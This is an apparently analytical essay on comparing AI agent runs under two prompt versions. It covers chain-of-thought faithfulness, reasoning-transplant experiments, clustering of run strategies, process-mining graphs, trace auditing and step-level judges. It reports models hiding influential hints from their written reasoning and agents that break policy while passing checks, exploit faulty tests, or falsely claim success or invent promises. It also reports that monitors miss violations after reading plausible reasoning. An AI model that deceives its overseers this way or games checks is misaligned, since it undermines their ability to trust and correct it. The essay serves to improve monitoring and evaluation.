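Even a perfect comparison of two reasoning texts is of limited use if the text had little to do with the agent's choice. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes several properties of reasoning. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning needed for the output, and is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Consistency between thought and response is a separate property, since a model can write a safe plan and then do something harmful. A text comparison needs only legible text, but most people would interpret the result as if the text were faithful.

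The best-known evidence that models' written reasoning can be unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Similarly, an instruction in a system prompt could easily change what an agent does without appearing in its reasoning.

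However, leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who point out that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Similarly, a reviewer comparing prompts who searches version 2's reasoning for the word "quickly" may find nothing, even though the agent's plans have become shorter.

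Experiments that edit the reasoning are more informative, and they show that it can strongly affect what the model does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In 396 tests, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much was transplanted. It gave the move it had originally made from that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

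They also added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. If the model's eventual choice had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the preferred move switched every time. If the probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence caused most of the effect.

Other agents are also easy to sway with inserted reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before 400 choices in the simulated household ALFWorld, and the original model followed it 81.75% of the time. After the model was trained to judge actions critically, it followed the rationale 28.25% of the time. How much the reasoning text affects an agent's choices therefore depends on the model's training, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

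These experiments show that a model will follow text someone else inserted, but not that its own text came before its decision. Okcu and colleagues tested this by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to choose a move. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an explicit choice, the preference nearly always settled before that choice appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found similarly that, in reasoning models on a range of tasks, the steps after a certain point left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The paper describes the transition as sharp, whereas it was gradual in the grid world, but in both studies much of the text came after the model had effectively decided.

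A difference between the second halves of two thoughts may therefore be unrelated to the actions that follow. It could also mislead a reviewer about when the model chose an action, because the model may have settled on a quick refund long before it writes that it will give one.

When removing an agent's reasoning changes its decision, the lost content may not be the cause. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on agents that decide whether to intervene or stay silent, found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought the decisions closer to those made with all of it, so the content had a modest effect. Tests that remove reasoning should therefore include the same filler control.

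How recent a thought is also matters. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted agents' past reasoning partway through their tasks. In one test on office work, keeping only the latest reasoning gave the same score as keeping everything (0.87), while deleting only the latest lowered it to 0.76. After an agent had saved its code to disk, clearing the reasoning left the score unchanged, although the agent then wrote about 2.5 times as much new reasoning. This suggests that a reviewer should focus more on the thoughts just before an action than on old thoughts whose results the agent has already saved.

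A model's actions can also contradict its reasoning. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses a signal for cases where a model mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The signal relies on fixed text patterns, so it will miss risks described in unexpected words. The shop could build a similar check for runs where the reasoning mentions the policy but the refund comes first.

One test suggests that reading the reasoning can make a reviewer miss more violations. According to Exame, when GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations, it missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped reviewers find problems. Still, a reviewer can apparently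 abandon a correct suspicion after reading a plausible explanation, so it would be sensible to have the judge assess the actions before reading the reasoning.

The link between written reasoning and action may also weaken over time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that further reinforcement learning, or training that rewards reasoning for looking good, could make written reasoning less faithful. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

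### Using the reasoning in a prompt comparison

The shop should therefore treat reasoning as another output of the agent and count what appears in it, as it would count tool calls. A judge that doesn't know the prompt version could label whether each run's reasoning contains a plan to pay before reading the policy. If such plans were more common under version 2 than chance could easily explain, the shop could say that the rewrite changed what the agent writes about refunds, and it would know which step to replay. If they were equally common under both versions, the shop could conclude much less, because the agent can act on an instruction without writing about it.

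To find out whether the text matters to the action, the shop could borrow the transplant from Okcu and colleagues. It would restore the history just after `get_order`, insert a thought recorded under one version, and sample the next few steps under each prompt. Suppose the agent pays before reading the policy at these rates:

| | Thought from version 1 | Thought from version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 prompt | 5% | 60% |
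| Version 2 prompt | 15% | 70% |

Changing the thought raises the rate by 55 points under either prompt, while changing only the prompt raises it by 10. In that case, most of the rewrite's effect would come through the written reasoning, and comparing thoughts would give a good early warning. If the prompt mattered much more than the thought, the shop could follow Docker's example and compare only the calls. The test should include a neutral thought of the same length as a control. It also requires a model whose reasoning developers can partly write themselves. They can do this with an open-weight model on their own servers, but usually not with a hosted model whose vendor withholds the reasoning.

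## Grouping runs by strategy

Comparing runs two at a time works for a handful of logs. With a hundred runs of each prompt version, the shop will probably care more about which strategies the agent uses under each version, and how often. A strategy is a route to the result that many runs share, such as "read the policy, then act". Two runs can follow the same strategy and still differ in wording, number of lookups and even tools.

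Suppose the shop runs the lamp task 100 times under each version, and the agent can now also escalate the case to staff. A reviewer sorts the runs by strategy into three groups. The last column shows the number of runs the shop would expect under each version if the edit had no effect.

| Strategy | Version 1 | Version 2 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy first | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Refund first | 20 | 60 | 40 |
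| Escalate | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under both versions, 95 of the 100 runs pass the final check, so the success rate shows no change. The shares of the strategies do change, and total variation distance measures by how much. If p and q are the shares under the two versions:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ × (0.40 + 0.40 + 0) = 0.40

At least 40% of the runs would have to switch strategy to turn one mix into the other. With shares like these, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.07 between two sets of 100 runs from the same version, and about 0.2 between two sets of 10 runs.

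A chi-square test measures how unlikely the table would be if the edit had no effect. For each cell, it divides the squared difference between the actual and expected counts by the expected count, then adds up the results. The policy-first cells contribute 20²/50 = 8 each, the refund-first cells contribute 20²/40 = 10 each, and the escalation cells contribute 0, for a total of 36. With two versions and three strategies, there are 2 degrees of freedom. If the edit had no effect, the total would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time and would reach 36 less than once in ten million times. If the runs came from several tasks, the shop could instead use the permutation test, shuffling the version labels within each task.

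The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends entirely on how the reviewer sorted the runs. With hundreds of long runs, software has to do most of the sorting.

### Clustering by hand-chosen features

One approach is to describe each run by a list of numbers and let an algorithm group similar lists. For the lamp task, the features might be the number of steps, the number of lookups, how far into the run the agent issues the refund, and whether it read the policy first.

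A common algorithm is k-means. The developer chooses the number of groups, k, and the software places k centres among the runs. It assigns each run to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its runs, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total

Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where x is the feature list of a run in group j and μⱼ is the centre of that group. The developer should first put the features on the same scale. Otherwise the number of steps, which can vary by dozens, will outweigh a yes-or-no feature.

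The choice of features limits which strategies the algorithm can find. Features that only count steps would not distinguish run A from run B, and neither would TraceProbe's profiles, so k-means might well put both runs in the same group.

In the largest example, *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 scaffolds, and the system prompt changed only as part of the scaffold. They described each configuration by 16 features, including the share of actions that explore or edit code, the point at which editing starts, and how often one error leads to another. They then compressed these into three combined features and used k-means to group the configurations into five types.

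| Type | Configurations | Median turns | Exploration in first quarter of run (%) | Tasks resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18 | 42.1 |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42 | 57.6 |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34 | 49.8 |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32 | 42.1 |
| Compact, front-loaded | 25 | 14 | 96 | 46.3 |

Ma and colleagues clustered configurations instead of single runs because the median over a configuration's hundreds of runs is more stable than any one run. That makes sense for comparing 126 agents, but it would be a poor choice for the shop because it reduces each configuration to a single point, which can't show a mixture of strategies among its runs. If the policy-first share fell from 70% to 55%, most runs would still begin by reading the policy, so the median of that feature wouldn't change. The shop should cluster individual runs and then count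 how many from each version fall into each group.

### The same signal in different agents

A group of runs with many errors isn't necessarily following a bad strategy, because the relationship between errors and success varies from one agent to another. Ma and colleagues compared the runs that resolved their task with the runs that didn't, within each of the 119 configurations where this was possible. Successful runs tended to have a lower error rate in 47 configurations and a higher one in 48. Running a test after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. Length was more consistent, since successful runs were shorter in 111 configurations and longer in 4.

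Their explanation is that errors mean different things in different workflows. A string of errors may show that an agent exploring at length is lost, while errors may be a normal part of repairing the code for an agent that edits and tests in a tight loop.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If error rate were unrelated to success in every configuration, chance alone would produce a split close to 47 and 48. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 69% of the variation between configurations is more than sampling noise, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. For error rate, however, the real scaffold labels explained little more of the variation than randomly shuffled labels did, which counts against an explanation based on workflow. The configurations also resolved different tasks, so differences in difficulty could have reversed some of the signs. The counts are for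 configurations, not for the five types, so they don't show that errors are associated with success in one type and failure in another.

If the shop learned from version 1's logs that runs with many lookups tend to end badly, it should probably still check whether that is also true under version 2 before using it to judge the new prompt.

### Graphs of which action follows which

The second approach comes from process mining, a field that uses event logs to reconstruct how an organisation works. Its basic tool is the directly-follows graph. Each kind of action is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second action ever came straight after the first. Software can also count how often each transition occurs.

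*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) was an early application of process mining to AI agents. Fournier and colleagues ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. A manager agent was meant to pass the calculations to a calculator agent, but the resulting graph showed that in most runs the manager called the arithmetic tools itself.

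One study divides the points where runs split into decision points, where the agents' instructions call for different routes, and variation points, where the split is accidental. A language model told them apart by searching the instructions for a statement that would account for each split.

Then they changed the application, which makes this one of the few studies close to a prompt comparison. They first gave the manager an empty list of tools, but the new graph showed that the manager still called some tools. After they also reworded the task description and the manager's instructions, only the calculator called the tools. They used one input and looked for a change large enough to see by eye, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect a subtler one.

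Only 122 of their 290 runs reached the split they examined most closely. To detect a route that 1% of runs take from there, they would again need about 300 runs, all through that split, which means roughly 418 more runs in total. A team with 100 runs per version may have far fewer at the split it wants to study.

A directly-follows graph of the two lamp runs has these arrows:

- From run A: O → P, P → V, V → R, R → E
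- From run B: O → C, C → R, R → P, P → E

The combined graph also contains the route O → C → R → E, in which the agent pays and never reads the policy. Neither run took this route. The graph records only the most recent action at each step, so it can combine the start of one run with the end of another.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built graphs of this kind from twelve public datasets. The graphs had 7 to 43 nodes and took under a second to build. On a customer-service benchmark, one graph built from the runs of four models contained every transition that each model made. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the scaffold, tools and tasks shape an agent's routes more than the model does.

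That conclusion is uncertain because a graph built from all four models' runs would contain most of their transitions anyway. The measure also ignores how often each transition occurs. In the shop's example, all three strategies occur under both versions, so one graph could fit both perfectly even though 40% of the mix has shifted. To compare the prompts, the shop has to compare the transition counts.

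### Graphectory's phases

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Graphectory, a graph of a coding agent's actions. Each node is a distinct action with its arguments. One kind of arrow shows the order of the actions, and another shows how they move through the project's folders and files. A graph of single actions can be too detailed to show a strategy, but Graphectory also labels each action with a phase, which is localization (L, finding the bug), patching (P) or validation (V).

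The same call can belong to different phases depending on context. Running the test tool `pytest` counts as localization before the agent has edited any code and as validation afterwards. Labelling by context would also separate the two strategies in the lamp runs, even though both runs make the same call. The shop could label a policy read "check" if it comes before the refund and "late check" if it comes after.

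Graphectory then writes each run as a string, with numbers for repeated phases. Two models in the scaffold SWE-agent fixed the same Django bug with similar patches, but one run was L₅P₅LPV and the other was L₆P. Without the numbers, these are LPLPV and LP. SWE-agent's prompt includes a plan that amounts to LPV, and the second run skipped its validation phase. Liu and colleagues count the first run as following the plan because they allow an agent to return to an earlier phase.

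The analysis covered 4,000 runs, from two scaffolds and four models on 500 tasks. The runs averaged about 8 phase changes and the longest had 188, so grouping runs with identical strings would leave many tiny groups. Instead, the software finds the longest pattern that at least 30% of a set of runs contain. For easy tasks that agents resolved, this was often localization, patching, validation (L, P, V). When one of the weaker models failed on hard tasks, the pattern was localization followed by four rounds of patching and validation.

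Runs in the OpenHands scaffold had larger graphs than runs in SWE-agent. Liu and colleagues think the likely reason is OpenHands' more detailed system prompt, and their abstract even lists richer prompts as a cause of more complex graphs. But the two scaffolds also differ in their tools and limits, so the study can't isolate the effect of the prompt. Running OpenHands with a shortened prompt would test this directly.

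For large sets of runs, *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) adds a Sankey diagram, in which the width of each band shows how many runs move from one phase to the next. One diagram per prompt version would make a shift like the shop's easy to see. In a test, five people gave 21 correct answers out of 25 about runs with the viewer, compared with 2 out of 25 with a text viewer. However, everyone used the new viewer second, and the questions suited a visual search.

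### Strategies proposed by a language model

Comparing runs by features or phases requires knowing in advance what to look for. A language model can instead read the runs and propose the categories. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses this approach to group solutions to mathematics, physics and medical problems. Under the paper's prompt, the model must state its criteria before grouping anything and separate solutions only if their overall strategies differ completely.

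*FlowBalance* (2026) groups solutions by strategy in two steps. A model first summarises the strategy in each solution, without repairing mistakes or adding a method that isn't there, and then groups the anonymised summaries. Changes in notation, wording or the order of equivalent calculations don't count as a new strategy. Agent runs need a different rule about order, because paying before reading the policy is not equivalent to reading it first.

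A ready-made list of categories saves this effort. The taxonomy in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* has 10 kinds of action, such as planning, retrieval and executing, divided into 46 subtypes. It can show that one agent spends more of its steps executing than another. But these categories are too general to distinguish the shop's strategies, which use the same kinds of action in different orders.

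Whichever way a model arrives at a category, someone has to check how many runs really fit it. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, divide proposing and checking between different agents. "Scouts" read a sample of typically 50 to 200 runs and propose hypotheses, with quotations as evidence. Each "Investigator" then tests one hypothesis on the full set of runs or a large part of it. Its instructions contain several rules:

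- Label the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
- State how common the pattern is, and save a list of the runs that show it.
- Cite at least eight to ten pieces of evidence, each with an exact quotation and an explanation.
- Don't generalise from a comparison of fewer than 20 runs.
- Repeat detailed comparisons two or three times with different samples.

Only confirmed findings go into the report. For example, in one set of 250 runs on expert-level questions, 112 runs used Python and were incorrect. Of these, 94 contained code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

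The instructions also cover steps that an agent left out, which a text search can't find directly. A Scout imagines what the log would contain if the agent had taken the step, searches for that, and compares the runs that have it with those that don't. For the shop, this would be a good way to find refunds issued without a policy check.

Manglik and colleagues name the prompt version as one basis for comparing groups of runs, but their experiments don't test it. They mainly measured whether Insights Generator reports help developers. Six engineers who used one raised an agent's pass rate on spreadsheet tasks from 27.0% to 57.4%, while six who used a report from a simpler system reached 43.2%. Everyone in a group had the same report, so this compares only two reports. Twelve experts rated the two systems' individual findings almost equally, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

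The Investigators test the hypotheses on a set that includes the Scouts' sample, so a pattern that arose by chance in that sample is more likely to pass the test. The shop could avoid this by letting the model propose strategies from half the runs and counting them only in the other half.

### Checking the groups

All three approaches will produce groups whether or not the runs follow distinct strategies. The most important precaution is to pool the runs from both versions before grouping them. If the shop clusters each version separately, the largest group might contain 70% of runs under version 1 and 60% under version 2. These shares aren't comparable if the agent reads the policy before paying in the first group but pays first in the second. *FlowBalance* groups solutions separately for each training method, which is enough to count the strategies each method produces but not to compare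 the strategies' shares across methods.

Categories reused from old logs can also misrepresent new behaviour, as *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) warns in describing a system that sorts the steps of agent runs into a fixed set of categories. If the categories came only from version 1, a new strategy under version 2 would have to go into the nearest old one. Pooling runs from both versions avoids this, and a "none of these" option, which *Taxi* offers for some kinds of sorting, makes new behaviour easier to notice.

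The number of groups can change the result. With only two groups, "refund" and "escalate", both versions of the shop's prompt would split 90 to 10, so the distance between them would be zero. Developers often use the silhouette score to choose the number. For one item, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when the groups are well separated. Ma and colleagues got an average score of 0.40 with four groups and 0.32 with five, but chose five because four would have merged agents that locate the bug before editing with agents that alternate between editing and testing. Their choice is reasonable and doesn't affect their main results. The shop's result would be affected, so the shop should report the shares for several numbers of groups.

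Groups can also reflect task difficulty or run length rather than strategy. Liu and colleagues found that runs on harder tasks were longer and had more changes of phase, so an algorithm may separate easy tasks from hard ones. When both versions run the same tasks, such a split is more likely to hide an effect than to create one, because each version has the same share of hard tasks. Run length is a bigger problem because version 2's instruction to work quickly may shorten every run. If runs then moved from a "long" group to a "short" one, the shop would learn little about how the agent handles refunds.

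One remedy is to remove such influences from the features first. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, estimated how much each task and scaffold raises or lowers a feature and subtracted that amount. The shop could subtract each task's average across both versions. It should also list the strategies task by task, since an escalation share of 10% under both versions could come from expensive orders under one and cheap orders under the other.

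Zhao and colleagues also tested whether features are stable. They randomly split each model's runs on each kind of task in half, averaged the feature in each half, and calculated the correlation r between the halves. They kept a feature only if 2r/(1 + r), which corrects for each half having fewer runs, was at least 0.7. Features also had to be consistent across tasks and distinguish between models, and only 79 of 318 passed all three tests. The shop needs only the stability test, because a feature that changes on a single kind of task may still reveal an effect of the prompt.

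The groups need a similar test. The shop can draw 200 runs at random from its pool, allowing repeats, cluster them again, and see how often two runs that shared a group still do. It can also check whether the stated features predict the group. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) trains a decision tree on features of an agent's output and uses the result only if the tree predicts the labels of unseen runs with an F1 score of at least 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Neither test shows that the groups are useful, since groups based on length would probably pass both.

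As with labels for single steps, whoever sorts the runs shouldn't know the prompt version or the outcome. Even with the version's name removed, the reasoning may reveal it by repeating a phrase from the new prompt, and the log may also reveal the outcome. Before Gill and colleagues clustered the steps of their medical agent, they removed the final diagnosis because it reveals the graded answer.

Even unbiased labelling errors can hide part of a real difference. If the labeller mistakes each refund strategy for the other in 10% of runs, the policy-first shares become 65% and 33%, and the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Errors that are more common under one version could also create a false difference. To estimate the error rate, a person could sort 50 randomly chosen runs without seeing the software's labels. Reading some runs from the edges of each group would also help, because the typical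 ones nearly always look convincing.

No grouping method is a good way to find rare and dangerous behaviour. Among the 60 refund-first runs under version 2, there might be two in which the agent never reads the policy and one in which it refunds the wrong order. k-means has to put every run in some group, so these three would go unnoticed among the other 57. Some other algorithms leave unusual runs unassigned, and the shop should read all of those. For actions it already knows are dangerous, the shop should search every run with a fixed rule and report the count separately, however small.

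## What identical final results can hide

The shop's final check gave the same results under both prompts, even though the mix of strategies had shifted. A check covers only what someone thought to include, so two sets of runs can pass equally often and still differ in ways that matter.

### Seven kinds of hidden difference

Two agents can perform about equally well at very different costs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen agent systems on 555 business tasks, such as returns, bookings and money transfers. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83.6% of them for an estimated $16, and Claude Opus 5 completed 82.7% for $191. That comparison changes the model, but a prompt edit can have a similar, smaller effect. For example, the rewritten skills that Zhou and colleagues tested raised token use without clearly changing the success rate.

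An agent can also break a rule on the way to the right result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on airline and retail requests from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. GPT-5 then judged each run against the company's written policy and flagged violations in between 27% and 78% of the successful runs. The range is a rough guide because GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested. The violations include false statements about the policy and unanswered questions, which many companies would consider less serious than a forbidden refund.

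Side effects go unnoticed when they fall outside the check. In one run from Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated customer asked for a checkout of $15.50. The agent took the payment, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. The customer then asked for timestamps and identifiers that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly claimed that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again. The run passed the checks on the calls, their order and the reply. It failed only because the task specified a final balance of 155 points and the account had 310.

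An agent can give a correct answer without gathering any evidence for it. *AgentLTL* illustrates this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs have the same prompt and the same answer, but in one the agent searches the code and reads a file, while in the other it retrieves nothing. If someone later changes the code, an agent that answers from memory may give an outdated answer.

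Sometimes the test is at fault. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an apparent improvement that arose because a model sidestepped a defect in the test software. Much of it disappeared once an engineer fixed the defect. A model can also exploit a weak test unintentionally. In a test of nested loops from *AgentLTL*, a small model got six of seven answers right with very short runs that never executed the loops. Those runs also scored 0.96 out of 1 for following the procedure, so checking the procedure did not reveal the problem either.

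Helpful and harmful changes can cancel out in the total. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated their benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 15 tasks had gone from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. These changes happened by chance between runs of the same system, but a prompt edit that fixed 15 tasks and broke 15 others would produce the same totals.

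Finally, a route that works on one task may fail on the next. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing coding runs from eight models in one scaffold. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent blindly repeated failed attempts, undid its own progress, skipped testing or worked in a confused order. The cut-off was based on the score that best separated passing from failing runs in an earlier set, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a passing run that scored like a failing one. The paper did not test whether agents that pass this way fail more often on other tasks. Run B's early refund is a clearer example, since it would be wrong on an order that the policy excludes.

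### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

The most detailed study of such differences is *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, from May 2026. It compares the same agent's attempts at the same tasks with and without an attached skill, which is close to comparing attempts before and after a prompt edit. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 once with the skill and once without it on each of 49 software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, a public benchmark in which each task has a skill written for it.

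The software first turns each log into a list of events, which can be reads, writes, searches, executed commands or reasoning. Fixed rules then divide the list into phases. Orientation lasts until the first write, implementation covers the edits, validation covers tests and builds, debugging covers edits after a failed test, and finalization covers everything left after a successful test. Dynamic time warping then pairs the phases of the two runs, using a distance of 0 between phases of the same type and 1 between phases of different types.

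Within each pair of phases, the software matches steps by intent. It treats each piece of reasoning and the actions that follow it as one unit, and pairs units whose reasoning has a TF-IDF cosine similarity of at least 0.5. It then logs a divergence if the paired actions have different targets, write different content to the same target, or get different results, or if an action occurs in only one run.

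Matching by intent can miss a file that the agent wrote in only one trajectory, because that action may have no counterpart in the other. A separate pass therefore looks for files that the agent wrote with the skill and never touched without it. This pass found 112 divergences, many of them configuration files, documentation or tests that nobody had asked for. It would not find a file that the agent wrote only without the skill.

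The last stage checks each divergence for five patterns of influence. A detector for each pattern scores the divergence from 0 to 1 and reports the pattern if the score is at least 0.5. A divergence can fit several patterns or none. The counts below are calculated from the reported averages per task.

| Pattern | What the skill appears to do | Researchers' view | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | Supplies steps that the agent would otherwise omit | Helpful | 11 |
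| Edge-case prompting | Prompts the agent to handle unusual cases | Helpful | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | Causes extra work that ends in much the same code | Neutral | 42 |
| Surface anchoring | Leads the agent to copy text that doesn't suit the project | Harmful | 184 |
| Concept bleed | Leads the agent to add things outside the task | Harmful | 99 |

With the skills, the share of unit tests passed rose by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, and it did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. Three tasks improved, by 18.2, 14.3 and 4.0 points, and one lost 20 points, so the average is small partly because that loss offset some of the gains. Yet the software logged 696 divergences, about 14 per task, and 522 instances of the five patterns.

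The skill's effect on token use varied between tasks. With the skill, the agent used 1.91 times as many tokens on average, but the median was only 1.09 times. One task, setting up automated builds in GitLab, used 22 times as many tokens, and excluding that task lowers the average to about 1.49 times.

That task also undermines one of the paper's main findings, that skills help most on tasks of middling difficulty but often make the agent use many more tokens. The ten tasks in that group averaged 2.77 times the baseline token use. Without the GitLab task, the average falls to about 0.6, so the agent typically used fewer tokens with the skill. Two of the remaining nine tasks used only 1% and 2% of the baseline, probably because something unusual happened in the runs without the skill, such as the agent getting stuck.

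A pass rate near 100% can barely rise, however much the agent's behaviour changes. The paper emphasises that 80% of the patterns occurred on tasks where the agent passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. However, those tasks make up 37 of the 49, or 76%, so patterns were only slightly more common there than elsewhere.

### The task that lost 20 points

In the only task with a worse result, the agent had to write a set of prompt templates and a script to evaluate them. Its work passed every unit test without the skill, but 80% with it. The software logged nine divergences, but none of the five detectors fired on any of them.

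The researchers call this premature closure. By their account, the skill ends with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent with the skill stopped there, while the agent without it kept checking its work. They did not add this as a sixth pattern because they had only one task as evidence.

Their own list of tool calls makes the explanation less convincing. With the skill, the agent ran its script three times, ran the test suite once and looked at the results. Without the skill, it also ran the test suite once, though it made more checks in total. Stopping too early is therefore one possible reason for the lower score, but the agent may just have written a slightly different script. The drop might even be a single test out of five. Running the task ten more times in each condition would show whether the skill affected the score.

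### How much of this is chance?

The same problem affects the whole audit. The researchers had planned three runs per condition on 17 tasks, but instead ran all 49 tasks once per condition. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how much runs of the same task vary, and they did not compare two runs without the skill. Some of the 696 divergences are therefore certainly due to chance.

The share could be large. Writing different text to the same file counts as a divergence, and even identical agents seldom write identical text. Li, Shi and colleagues likewise found that runs with the same written guidance shared few exact commands. Two runs without a skill might well produce several divergences per task, many of them harmless differences in arguments.

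The patterns are better evidence of the skill's influence, because several detectors compare the agent's work with the text of the skill. An agent is unlikely to reproduce a distinctive phrase from a document it never received. But the copying detector accepts matches as short as three words or symbols, and skills about programming contain a lot of common code, so some matches may be coincidental.

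A fair control would compare two runs without the skill, treating one as if it had the skill. If surface anchoring appeared four times per task in the real comparison and once every two tasks in the control, most of the real instances would be due to the skill. The control would take only 49 more runs.

Even the instances that the skill caused may not be harmful. On a task about writing safe shell scripts, the software found surface anchoring ten times, yet the share of tests passed rose by 18.2 points, and the researchers accept that some of the copied lines were correct. Surface anchoring was most common on the 37 high-scoring tasks, averaging 4.4 instances per task. Only one of those tasks lost any points, and it was the only one where no detector fired. Either the copied text caused damage that the tests don't cover, or much of it was harmless. We can't tell which, because the researchers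 didn't check the detectors against human judgements.

The audit is still good evidence that behaviour can change while the pass rate stays the same, because even a fraction of the copied text and extra files would be enough to show this. The counts are not a reliable measure of how much skills matter.

### Checking the reply, the end state or the steps

How much an outcome check misses depends on what it covers. Each task in the benchmark by Banerjee and colleagues has its own list of checks, which may include the calls, their arguments and order, the reply, the final state of the records, and anything the agent must not do. A run succeeds only if it passes them all. For four of the systems, the researchers also calculated the success rate from the reply alone, which overstated it by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Adding the check on required calls removed 45 to 50 apparent successes per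 system.

The gap would probably be smaller if a reviewer read every reply. Only 402 of the 555 tasks have a criterion for the reply, and the other 153 pass that stage automatically. Some eliminated runs may also have been valid, if the agent met the customer's need without making a call the task required.

Even on the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, most failures did not involve breaking one. Agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs on those tasks but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Cao and colleagues reported high violation rates, but they had a judge compare each run with the whole policy, while this benchmark tests only the prohibitions listed for each task.

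Checking the final database state catches an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success" and contrasts it with "corrupt success", where the agent breaks the rules but leaves the database correct, so the same check misses it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests this distinction on a simulated refund desk much like the shop's. A fixed script handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies. Software then makes one change to a correct run, such as leaving out the eligibility check.

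Every faulty run therefore has a matching correct run, so Mohammadi could measure how much more often a judge flagged the faulty one. Both judges below use the same 14-billion-parameter model, but one receives only the request and the reply, while the other receives the whole trajectory and instructions to check each step. The last two columns show the percentage-point difference in flag rates between faulty and correct runs.

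| Fault | Does the end state reveal it? | Judge of the reply | Judge of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0 | 100 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 0 | 100 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | Only if a restocking fee applies | 0 | 100 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 66 | 96 |
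| Adds an invented promise to the reply | No | 16 | 18 |

The judge that graded the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with each of the first four faults. Those faults leave the reply unchanged, so it flagged the matching correct runs just as often and could not tell the two apart. A team that tested such a judge only on faulty runs would greatly overestimate its ability to detect these faults.

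Checking the end state would catch 125 of the 300 faulty runs. The third row shows a route that fails on other tasks. Skipping the eligibility check doesn't change the result if the customer is due a full refund, but if a restocking fee applies, the agent refunds too much. An agent that always skips the eligibility check would pass a test set with only full refunds.

The last row shows the risk of relying entirely on the steps. In one run, the reply falsely claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A prompt comparison should therefore check the final reply against the tool results separately.

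Real faults may also be harder to find than these. When the same model acted as the agent in 60 cases, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. A judge told to check each step flagged only six of the 13.

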